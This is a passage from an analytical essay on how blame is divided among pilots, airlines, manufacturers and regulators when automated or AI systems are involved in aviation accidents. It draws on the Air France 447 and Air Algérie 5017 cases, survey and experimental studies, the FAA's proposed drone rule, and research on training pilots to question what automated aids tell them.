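3. A synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying kept raising it.
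4. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 40 degrees. The computers rejected such extreme readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled.
5. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

The warning therefore seemed to discourage the right action and encourage the wrong one. The two sidesticks are not linked mechanically, so neither first officer could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the three did not work out that the aircraft had stalled. One pilot said that they had lost control, did not understand anything and had tried everything.

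The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded in its 2012 final report that the frozen tubes had started the sequence and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. It also described weaknesses in training, in communication between the pilots and in the feedback the aircraft's systems gave them. According to Elish, American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. A typical CNN report opened with their failure to react properly. It mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew of icing problems with these tubes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

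Elish concedes that the pilots had enough information to respond, but argues that the system had made that information hard for them to use. The two first officers had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus aircraft, and then had to take over without warning during an emergency.

### Acquittal and conviction

A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. It found that they had been careless, but that nobody had proved for certain that their carelessness caused the Rio-Paris crash. It still held them liable under civil law, as Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports. The prosecutors appealed, although they had asked the court to drop the charges.

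On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week retrial, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum for a company, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. The appeal judges thought the lower court had looked at each fault separately, when it should have asked how the faults had combined to create the situation the pilots faced. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, a summary of the court's reasons, French case law allows a conviction for a fault that contributed to an accident, even if it was not the only cause.

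The court found four faults by Airbus, two of which concerned the tubes. Airbus had underestimated how serious their failures were and had not properly informed the airlines that used them. It knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents before the crash. Air France had not trained its pilots for this kind of failure and had taken too little notice of reports from crews who had been through similar incidents.

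Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, so the convictions are not final. That court reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. WTOP reported that the appeals could prolong the case for years.

The conviction supports Elish's view that the companies had more to do with the crash than the early headlines suggested. Throughout the case, the companies denied criminal liability and pointed to the pilots' errors, as one would expect if the crew were a moral crumple zone. But the conviction also shows that misplaced blame can later be corrected. In the Therac-25 case, investigators had time to find the fault because publicity was delayed. After Flight 447, the headlines came first. The correction took 17 years, and most people who formed an opinion of the pilots in 2012 will never read the judgment.

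### Whether the companies' guilt clears the crew

When the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, it must have meant that they alone were at fault, not that they alone caused it. A pilot had pulled the nose up into a stall, and the court treated the pilots' actions as part of the causal chain. It did not rule out piloting errors, but the presiding judge told the court that the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that nothing could be held against them.

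That conclusion doesn't follow from the companies' guilt, because two people can be fully to blame for the same harm. For example, a mechanic might knowingly leave a bolt loose and a pilot might knowingly take off with it loose. The French court also couldn't try the pilots of Flight 447, because they had died. The judges had to decide whether the companies' faults had contributed to the crash, and they could do so without deciding whether the crew had acted as competent pilots would.

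The case against the crew is that lowering the nose in a stall is one of the first things any pilot learns. The airspeed readings also returned within about a minute, while recovery was still possible. And none of the 20 incidents that count against Airbus ended in a crash, which suggests that crews could cope.

Even a competent crew can fail to recover from a fault that most crews survive, especially at night, with a storm outside and a captain who has just left to rest. Nobody had prepared these pilots to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings. They also had to interpret a stall warning that stopped when they made the stall worse.

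The pilots have a strong excuse, although it covers some errors better than others. The first pull on the stick was a startled reaction that lasted seconds, and it hardly makes sense to blame anyone for being startled. The crew had longer to recognise the stall, so their failure to do so would be easier to criticise if they had been well trained and the warning had been consistent. The captain was on a normal rest period and had very little time after he returned. The judge's remark that nothing could be held against the pilots slightly overstates the evidence, but it is closer to the truth than the headlines that blamed them.

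### Air Algérie 5017

Four months after the Air France ruling, another Paris court convicted another airline, Spain's Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter over a crash in which sensors had iced up. On 24 July 2014, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers stalled in a storm and crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board. Swiftair owned the aircraft and had leased it, with its crew, to Air Algérie.

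Investigators found that the anti-icing system was off and that ice crystals had formed on pressure sensors, according to MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116*. The autothrottle used these sensors to estimate engine thrust. The ice made the readings too high, so the autothrottle reduced power. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, until the wing stalled.

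The crew had missed the need to switch on the anti-icing system and the loss of speed that followed. The MD-83's systems kept working on false data and hid the problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge had warned that automatic control could. On Air France Flight 447, by contrast, the autopilot disconnected at once amid a burst of alarms, and the pilots needed manual skill and a clear head. The MD-83 crew needed to supervise the systems actively well before the stall. A pilot who expected a steady cruising speed and saw it falling had a reason to look at the engines.

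That makes the MD-83's pilots look more open to criticism, but they may not have been fit to supervise well. According to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d'Air Algérie*, the prosecution said that the captain had not attended a compulsory refresher session on anti-icing and that both pilots were returning from a long period of inactivity. The captain is partly to blame for his ignorance if he skipped the session, but the airline, Swiftair, is to blame if it never scheduled the session.

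On 28 September 2026, the court found that negligence in Swiftair's training had "certainly contributed" to the accident and fined the company 225,000 euros. It also ordered Swiftair to pay about 300,000 euros to the associations that had joined the case, as ABC Color's *Francia condena a 225.000 euros a la española Swiftair por siniestro aéreo* (2026) reports. Swiftair had ten days to appeal and maintains that its training met the standards in force. A Spanish court had ended a separate case in 2016 without a trial.

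Swiftair also argued that Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, was at fault for technical defects and poor manuals, but the court rejected this. As in this case, an accused company may blame someone other than its crew. An airline that calls its pilots incompetent draws attention to how it trained them, so blaming the manufacturer is more convenient.

### Blame in a team with an AI

Elish's evidence comes from the press. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used experiments to test whether pairing a person with an AI changes how much responsibility people assign to that person. In four studies with 1,801 online participants, they described a bank loan team made up of a person and either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or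 lending people more than they could repay, but nothing indicated which member had caused it.

Participants either imagined being on the team or read about another employee who was. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two members, where higher numbers assigned more responsibility to the human.

| Study and situation | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
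|---|---|---|
| 1: participant on the team | 48 | 41 |
| 2: another employee, serious harm | 65 | 51 |
| 2: another employee, minor harm | 65 | 54 |
| 3: participant on the team | 59 | 48 |
| 4: participant on the team | 56 | 45 |
| 4: another employee | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. Participants thought an AI was less free to decide for itself than a human colleague, and in the second study this belief accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. Whether they thought the AI had a mind made no detectable difference.

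The result is consistent across the four studies, but the effect in the first study was small (d = 0.24) and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Participants judged fictional bank employees in scenarios where nobody died. A pilot who has survived a crash, or a jury that has heard weeks of evidence, might divide responsibility differently. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite research in which people were eager to blame an algorithm, though mostly when it acted on its own.

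Nyilasy and colleagues say an even split of the blame would have been rational, because participants had no reason to blame one team member more than the other. But an AI, like an autopilot, cannot take a share of the blame, so participants may have correctly thought that only the human could answer for a decision. The slider did not let them assign blame to the people who built the AI or the managers who put it on the team.

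Lay judgments like these are weak evidence of what anyone deserves, since most people can agree that a pilot is to blame and be wrong. They are better evidence of how people assign blame. If people shift responsibility towards the human before they know who did what, an investigator, juror or airline manager should be suspicious of a strong first impression that the pilot was at fault. They may also have to decide what happens to the pilot's licence or job.

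### Just culture and the families

Aviation has tried to limit the damage that blame can do. Under a just culture, an airline or authority does not punish pilots for honest mistakes that are in keeping with their training and experience, but it still punishes gross negligence and wilful violations. The main purpose is to encourage crews to report errors, because many cause no harm and are discovered only if the crew mentions them.

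Under Annex 13, the ICAO standards on investigating accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Witnesses are likely to speak more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to convict them. Annex 13 also calls for states to protect cockpit voice recordings, although a state's authorities may release them if they decide the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

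Once an accident report is public, it is hard to keep explaining the cause separate from assigning blame. An investigator who writes that a crew did not diagnose a stall may only be describing a cause, but readers easily take it as an accusation, as happened with Air France Flight 447. Lawyers also argue over the same technical facts in court.

Just culture also limits punishment, but it doesn't settle whether a pilot is morally to blame. A captain who forgets a routine check through ordinary carelessness may be a little to blame, but punishing her could reduce safety overall. Someone else has to decide where ordinary carelessness ends and gross negligence begins, usually knowing how the flight ended.

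Bereaved families may object that all this puts the profession's interests ahead of theirs. They are owed an answer about who wronged them, which a technical report does not provide. Sandrine Tricot, whose husband died on Air Algérie 5017, waited 4,449 days for the Swiftair verdict. She told the BBC that the amount of money had never been the goal and described the conviction as a step towards recognising criminal responsibility. Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France* reports that prosecutors in the Air France case criticised the airline for never offering a sincere word of comfort.

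The objection is right that people still owe something to an accident's victims even if they prevent future accidents. But much of what these families asked for was accountability, meaning an explanation and an admission from those at fault. A court can provide some of this by trying a company, without punishing a pilot for an honest mistake.

Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Air France Flight 447, wants the executives of the time to go to prison. French law makes that difficult, because a person who indirectly caused a death is criminally liable only for a serious or deliberate fault, while ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company.

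Prosecuting companies could also discourage them from cooperating with investigators. But the Air France ruling gives airlines a reason to heed their pilots' reports, since one of Air France's faults was paying too little attention to them. A just culture encourages crews to report incidents, but this does little good if nobody acts on the reports.

### Moral injury

Operators can also blame themselves. Moral injury is the psychological harm people suffer when they feel they have betrayed their moral beliefs, or that an institution they served has made them do so. Devitt discusses it among soldiers who use AI to select targets. Armies usually attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whom an organisation has put in a position where they can hardly act well. They may suffer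 undeserved blame, moral injury or both.

Devitt's evidence on moral injury comes mostly from the crews of military drones. In a 2019 air force study, about 6 percent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and Devitt stresses that most drone pilots suffer neither the disorder nor moral injury. We can infer little about airline pilots from that figure, because drone pilots kill people on purpose. The idea of a cooked apple applies to airline pilots more easily. An airline puts a captain in a similar position when it gives her a system she cannot check and too little time to override it, then holds her responsible for the result. She may also judge herself too harshly, since participants in experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues held themselves more responsible when their teammate was an AI.

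It is not always a mistake to feel bad about an outcome that was not one's fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. A captain can feel it if a passenger dies after she follows a system's wrong recommendation, even if she did nothing wrong. Her colleagues shouldn't try to talk her out of all regret, but they can help her see how little she could have known. The pilots' associations want a record of the system's output, which would make this easier for her to believe than reassurance alone.

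## Dividing responsibility among crews, airlines, manufacturers and regulators

When a captain could not have known that an automated system's recommendation was wrong, someone else may deserve the blame, such as the engineers who built the system or the airline that bought it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines nobody would deserve the blame, a problem he named the responsibility gap.

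### Matthias's argument

Matthias was writing about machines that learn. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance and describes it to the operator. The manufacturer answers for a machine that departs from the description, and the operator answers for using it in a way the description rules out.
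3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its behaviour comes to depend on experience that the manufacturer did not supply.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case.
5. Neither of them is therefore responsible for it, and nobody else is better placed to be.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to face the gap.

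The third step does not fit the AI-based systems that airlines are likely to use soon, because EASA's proposed rules would stop safety-related systems from learning in service. But engineers may still be unable to predict how a neural network that has stopped learning will respond to an untested input. In a cockpit, the argument therefore has to rest on how hard the system is to understand, so the fourth step is the one to examine.

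### Replies to the argument

One reply is that somebody chose to use the system, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a system makes no serious error in 10,000 test cases that fairly represent airline flying. If its true error rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of this result would be about 5 percent (0.9997^10,000). The true rate is therefore probably lower, but it may not be zero. An airline that uses the system 20,000 times a year should prepare for up to six serious errors, though nobody can predict on which flights they will occur.

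Knowing the risk is often enough to make someone blameworthy, as it was for the relief captain who gave up his seat on Aeroflot Flight 593. An airline that introduces a system without preparing its crews for errors is in a similar position. The first step of Matthias's argument is therefore too strong if it requires people to foresee the particular error.

This reply works only if someone took the risk carelessly. A passenger may still be hurt through nobody's fault, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than crews do without it and everyone has prepared for the remaining ones. People accept this when a well-inspected bolt breaks. They may find it harder to accept when a machine compares three airports and picks the wrong one, because that looks like a decision and someone usually answers for a decision, but the resemblance isn't a good reason to find someone to blame.

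Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible even when none of its members is responsible for the whole outcome. Suppose three airline managers must decide whether to introduce a system, and agree that they should do so only if the manufacturer has tested it enough and the airline has trained its crews enough.

| Manager | Enough testing? | Enough training? | Introduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
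| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the airline's policy is to vote on the two questions and act on the answers, it will introduce the system even though two of the three managers oppose it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting puzzles like this one to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. An airline can also explain its decision, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, which is much of what people expect of someone responsible. The French appeal court in the Air France 447 case convicted two companies without having to convict any manager.

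Critics object that a company feels no guilt, and that shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision end up paying its fines. These are reasons to choose penalties carefully, but they don't show that the company did nothing wrong. Holding the company responsible also doesn't excuse the people inside it, since somebody chose the voting policy and manager A may have had poor reasons for both answers.

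A third reply is that sometimes nobody is to blame, but blame is only one response to harm. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers most international flights, an airline must compensate passengers injured in an accident whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit that is now a little over 200,000 dollars each. The passengers can also receive an explanation, and the manufacturer can fix the problem, even if nobody is to blame. But a company that was at fault might prefer to pay and say nothing, so compensation should not end the search for an explanation.

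### Many hands

Companies often face a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 when writing about government officials. When several people each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible for all of it. Several of them may meet the conditions for blame, which nobody does in a responsibility gap, but each person's part looks too small to explain what happened.

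For example, five teams work on software that calculates landing distances. Each makes an optimistic assumption, about tyre wear or how quickly pilots brake for instance, that makes the calculated distance 40 metres too short. For one landing, the software predicts that the aircraft will stop with 150 metres of runway left. The errors total 200 metres, so the aircraft runs 50 metres off the end. If any one team had got its assumption right, the aircraft would still have overrun by 10 metres.

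Each team can truthfully say that the aircraft would have left the runway even without its mistake. But each team had a duty to be accurate, and somebody should have had the job of adding up the assumptions and testing the total. If the manufacturer gave nobody that job, its managers are at fault for more than any one team's 40-metre error. Assigning the job would do little to close a true responsibility gap, where nobody had the relevant knowledge or could reasonably have got it.

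### Matching duties to control

Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The manufacturer chooses the data that an AI-based system uses, what the crew sees and how the system behaves when information is missing. It should therefore design the system so that crews can check it in the time they have, and it should tell airlines and regulators about the weaknesses it finds. Boeing breached this duty of disclosure when it failed to tell crews about MCAS.

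The airline decides whether to buy the system, and it controls procedures, rosters and training. It should turn the manufacturer's warnings into guidance crews can use, give pilots enough rest to supervise properly and follow up their reports. The regulator can refuse approval or attach conditions. It depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence, but it can ask for tests the manufacturer left out. The crew controls the flight within the limits the others have set, and has a duty to supervise actively.

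A party that gives a task to someone else may still be responsible for it. If a manufacturer could easily have removed a dangerous fault but only mentions it in a manual, it still has a duty to remove it. The other parties' duties also do not replace the crew's. Holford warns that spreading responsibility could erode pilots' skills, which is a reason to keep the crew's part demanding.

### One wrong recommendation

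Suppose an airliner has lost part of its braking and needs a long runway. An AI-based system recommends an airport 12 minutes away and calculates that the aircraft will stop with 400 metres to spare. The calculation uses a runway report that is 50 minutes old, and heavy rain has since left standing water. The captain accepts the recommendation, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway and four passengers break bones.

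The manufacturer knew from its tests that the system keeps using the last report when its data link fails. It could have made a small change to display the report's age, but instead it added a sentence to the technical manual. The airline's engineers read the sentence but did not change the pilots' procedures. The regulator approved the system after trials in which the data link never failed, although such failures are common. The crew had time to ask the controller about the runway, an obvious question for an aircraft with weak brakes, but did not.

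Any one of the four could have prevented the accident by doing its job, unlike the five software teams. Each could also complain that the other three should have stopped it. The complaint would be true, but it wouldn't excuse anyone. The blame changes if the facts change:

| Version | Manufacturer | Airline | Regulator | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four failed, as above | To blame | To blame | To blame | To blame |
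| The display showed the report's age in red, the airline had trained crews to check it, and only the crew failed | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | To blame, more heavily |
| The manufacturer hid the fault, and the controller had the same old report | To blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Nobody could reasonably have found the fault, and the controller had the same old report | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

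Responsibility has no fixed total to be divided among the parties. If it did, the crew would carry all of it in the second version and perhaps a quarter in the first. The crew deserves less blame in the first version, but only because nobody had told the pilots that the report might be old. If an official had also taken a bribe to approve the system, that would be another serious wrong, but it would not reduce the crew's responsibility for failing to ask about the runway.

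Compensation differs from blame because the loss has a fixed size. If the passengers' injuries cost 1 million euros, a court can divide that sum among the four parties, and their shares must add up to 1 million. People who speak of shares of blame may be borrowing this idea from the law of damages. The slider in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues also made participants divide a fixed total.

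### What aviation professionals think

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals responded to eight imagined cases. The case about responsibility is set in a German air traffic control centre in 2035. An AI-based "Digital Executive" detects conflicts between aircraft and resolves them itself, while a human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The system fails and two aircraft come too close together, without further consequences. The survey asked respondents to choose which party should be held responsible, then asked the same question with "accountable" in place of "responsible".

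| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider, which deploys the system | 79 (34.2%) | 90 (39.0%) |
| Designer | 53 (22.9%) | 30 (13.0%) |
| Approval or oversight authority | 36 (15.6%) | 63 (27.3%) |
| Manufacturer | 34 (14.7%) | 35 (15.2%) |
| Human planner | 29 (12.6%) | 13 (5.6%) |

The deploying organisation comes first in both columns and the human planner last. Thirty-nine percent of respondents named the deployer as accountable, and 6 percent named the end user. EASA's summary describes the two parties as 39 percent and 6 percent accountable, but the figures do not show how anyone would divide accountability between the parties. Several respondents objected in their comments to naming only one party, and some wanted everyone except the planner to share accountability.

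The ranking also depends on how the options are divided. Designers and manufacturers are listed separately, although one company may do both jobs. Together they received 87 answers (38 percent) on responsibility, more than the deployer, and 65 (28 percent) on accountability, still fewer than the deployer.

These answers seem to conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people tend to be held more responsible when they work with an AI. But EASA's respondents knew that the AI had failed, and had four other parties to choose from. Some still expected the human to suffer for the AI's failure. One wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine."

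The sample can't represent the profession. EASA circulated the survey through its AI community and online for three weeks, ending in January 2024, and participation was voluntary. About 81 percent of respondents were men, 77.5 percent had more than ten years' experience, 76 percent worked directly with AI-based systems and 17 percent worked for regulators. The published profile groups most of the others under technical areas of aviation, so it doesn't show how many were pilots. The survey also had no question about who should be held responsible for an error in a cockpit.

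Berlenga also writes that two thirds of respondents did not accept at least one of the eight cases, but the number given later is 171 of 231, or 74 percent. Rejecting a single case was enough to be counted, so this does not mean that 74 percent reject AI in aviation. In the air traffic control case, 40 of the 201 people who answered the acceptance question rejected working with the system, and 116 leaned towards accepting it.

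Respondents agreed most strongly on the need for rules, with all but four of the 231 wanting regulation of accountability for highly automated systems. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 kept the user accountable at Level 2, where systems can already decide and act, although respondents had named the user less often than any other answer.

### A share for the machine

One respondent added the Digital Executive itself, which was not on the survey's list, as a party that should be accountable. One argument for this is that the system selected the action, and the people around it may have had little influence on the choice. Companies aren't human either, yet they can own money, lose lawsuits and pay compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar legal status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A robot with its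 own insurance fund could compensate an injured person without a long dispute about which company was at fault.

But people or companies would still have to put money in the fund, and a law could require them to insure the system without making it a legal person. In 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The comparison with companies is also weak as a moral argument. A company acts through people who can understand a complaint, feel ashamed and decide to do better, but a diversion system can do none of these things, so switching it off punishes only its owner.

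In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner ask whether a machine might have to explain its reasoning as if under oath, and what punishing it would look like. They leave the answers to law and politics. They also describe an application to register an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on a patent. The US Patent Office refused in 2020 because American law allows only natural persons to be inventors. The British office accepted that a machine could create something, but not that it could claim the rights. A similar distinction applies to harm, since a system can cause an injury without being able to take responsibility for it.

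A machine that understood reasons, cared about what it had done and could answer for it might be morally responsible. There is no good evidence that the systems now proposed for cockpits can do these things. Even if a machine did deserve blame, that would not reduce the blame its makers deserved, because blame has no fixed total.

### Moral hazard

People who expected part of the blame to fall on the machine might also become less careful. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the consequences. For example, drivers whose insurance covers every scratch have less reason to avoid scratches, so insurers make them pay the first part of each claim.

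Morris and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen with autonomous systems. In one, a company passes the risk to another party. In their example, a student called Billy buys a drone to film his school band in a parade. The seller all but guarantees that it is safe and doesn't mention that it often loses navigation and communication. During the parade, the drone falls on a flute player and cuts her head. Morris and colleagues criticise Billy for not asking more questions, which is partly fair, but the seller knew about the fault and hid it.

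On their account, there would have been no moral hazard if the seller had disclosed the known faults and sold the drone "as is". Disclosure may settle matters between the seller and Billy, but Melissa never agreed to anything. Airline passengers are in her position. A manufacturer that discloses a weakness to an airline has been honest with its customer but may still owe the passengers a safer design.

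Blaming pilots too readily creates the same kind of hazard. Suppose a manufacturer could correct a fault for 2 million euros and prevent harm expected to cost 5 million. It would correct the fault if it had to bear the whole cost of the harm. But if courts and newspapers blame the pilots, so that the manufacturer expects to bear only 30 percent of that cost, or 1.5 million, it saves money by leaving the fault in place. A moral crumple zone can therefore make flying less safe as well as being unfair to the crew.

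In the other kind of moral hazard, people shift risk to the machine itself. Morris and colleagues at NASA apply this to the Uber safety driver in Arizona, who spent 36 percent of the drive watching a television show on her phone. American investigators attributed her inattention partly to complacency about the automation. Morris and colleagues prefer the explanation that she had rarely needed to intervene, came to feel safe and shifted the risk to the car. They call their paper speculative, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

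Calling the Uber driver's behaviour moral hazard in the economists' sense is also a stretch, because the harm fell on the pedestrian and not on the car. An airline pilot has more reason than she did to stay careful, because a pilot who trusts a bad descent path will be in the crash. Someone who supervises an aircraft from the ground does not have that reason.

### A drone rule without a pilot

The United States may soon have many such supervisors. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed a new part 108 of its regulations for drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight on jobs such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly up to 400 feet high.

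According to Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating*, a person flying a small drone under the existing rules needs either a remote pilot certificate or direct supervision by a remote pilot in command who can take over immediately. Part 108 would replace the remote pilot in command with two roles inside the operating company. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and neither role would require a pilot certificate.

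The FAA reasons that because systems now control these drones, some responsibilities should move from individuals to organisations, an approach called a corporate responsibility model (DroneXL, *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained*, 2025). A coordinator could change a drone's speed, altitude or heading with simple commands but could not fly it with a joystick. If the manufacturer's approved instructions did not require a coordinator, the drone could fly with no one watching it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to the loss of direct pilot control.

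The proposal follows the principle that duties should match control. The company would choose the drones, routes and training and answer for them. But the operations supervisor would also be directly responsible for, and the final authority over, the safe operation of all the company's drones. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) traces this duty to section 108.305(c)(1) of the proposal. The wording is close to that of section 91.3, which applies to a pilot in command responsible for one aircraft.

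A supervisor with 200 drones in the air cannot watch each one, so blaming that person for a single collision could create a new moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to ask whether the supervisor trained the coordinators, grounded drones with known faults and refused to operate with too few staff. A supervisor can control these things if the company provides enough money and independence.

Part 108 is not yet law. The proposal drew just over a million comments. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period only on right-of-way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another, according to its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final text will be very close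 to the public one. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July 2026, and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it.

The FAA's reason for removing the drone pilot doesn't apply to an airliner with working controls and two trained pilots. An airline captain has duties because they can still disconnect the autopilot, question a recommendation or choose another runway. If the captain of a future airliner could give only the simple commands available to a flight coordinator, it would be hard to justify keeping the captain as responsible as today while drone rules moved the remote pilot's responsibility to the company.

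## Training pilots to question a system's output

A captain can question a recommendation only if she knows what to ask and has practised asking it under pressure. Telling pilots to stay critical is not enough. Clinicians reading chest X-rays, for example, followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers. Critical evaluation means testing a recommendation before deciding whether to accept it. It is easier to teach if instructors divide it into skills they can observe.

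| Skill | What the pilot does | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the system fails | Names the information it leaves out and the conditions in which it does badly | Expects it to be equally good everywhere |
| Forming a view first | Picks an airport, and a reason for it, before looking at the recommendation | Can discuss only the system's answer |
| Checking independently | Consults a source that does not share the system's data | Reads the same data on another screen |
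| Judging the time | Decides how long a check may take and acts when that time is up | Keeps checking while smoke fills the cabin, or hurries with an hour of spare fuel |
| Acting on a doubt | Overrides the system, or asks the other pilot, the controller or the airline | Notices something odd and says nothing |

Pilots who form their own view before seeing a system's recommendation can compare the two, as active supervision requires. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, similarly recommends that doctors assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice, look for contradictions between the two, and pause if they find any. It also recommends that they practise with advice that is deliberately wrong. This approach is sensible, but the review does not test it.

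Crews find it hardest to judge how much time they have when something startles them. Researchers have taught airline pilots a four-step routine for such moments: take a deep breath and relax the shoulders, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis, then make a plan and carry it out. Pilots have to do anything that can't wait, such as lowering the nose in a stall, before they start the routine.

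### Which skills fade

The NASA study that found pilots' hand flying mostly intact also tested how they dealt with false information (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The researchers secretly switched off the warnings that normally signal a failed instrument, then gave each of the 16 pilots a lagging altimeter, a skewed heading indicator and a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, did not point out problems.

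| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones nearby. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who checked also strayed that far, which suggests that checking helps only if the pilot does it early enough and acts on the result.

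None of the 16 pilots practised navigating without the flight management computer. When they had to navigate without it, only one completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway without a significant error. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found that the thinking skills needed for instrument flying deteriorated within four months, while the skills of scanning instruments and handling the controls held up well. The pilots in that experiment had stopped flying altogether, so the four-month interval may not apply to airline crews, but the result suggests that a yearly training session would be too infrequent.

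Seven pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures without teaching a general approach. With only 16 pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the training. The researchers recommend practising the thinking skills more often. Computer-based simulators may work well enough for this in place of full ones.

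### Practising with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing a failure teaches people more than hearing about one. They had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to find faults by hand, then practised with the aid on another day.

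The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For one group, it handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter told the students what they had missed. Both groups then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults.

The aid worked for the first nine faults but failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second missed it too. The first group had probably learned from its own mistake by then.

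But the students became more careful only about the alarm. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory with the opposite result. Students who had experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. A captain who has practised rejecting a wrong airport may therefore still trust the same system to alert her when she needs to divert.

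Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so an instructor who only counted the instruments they looked at would have passed them.

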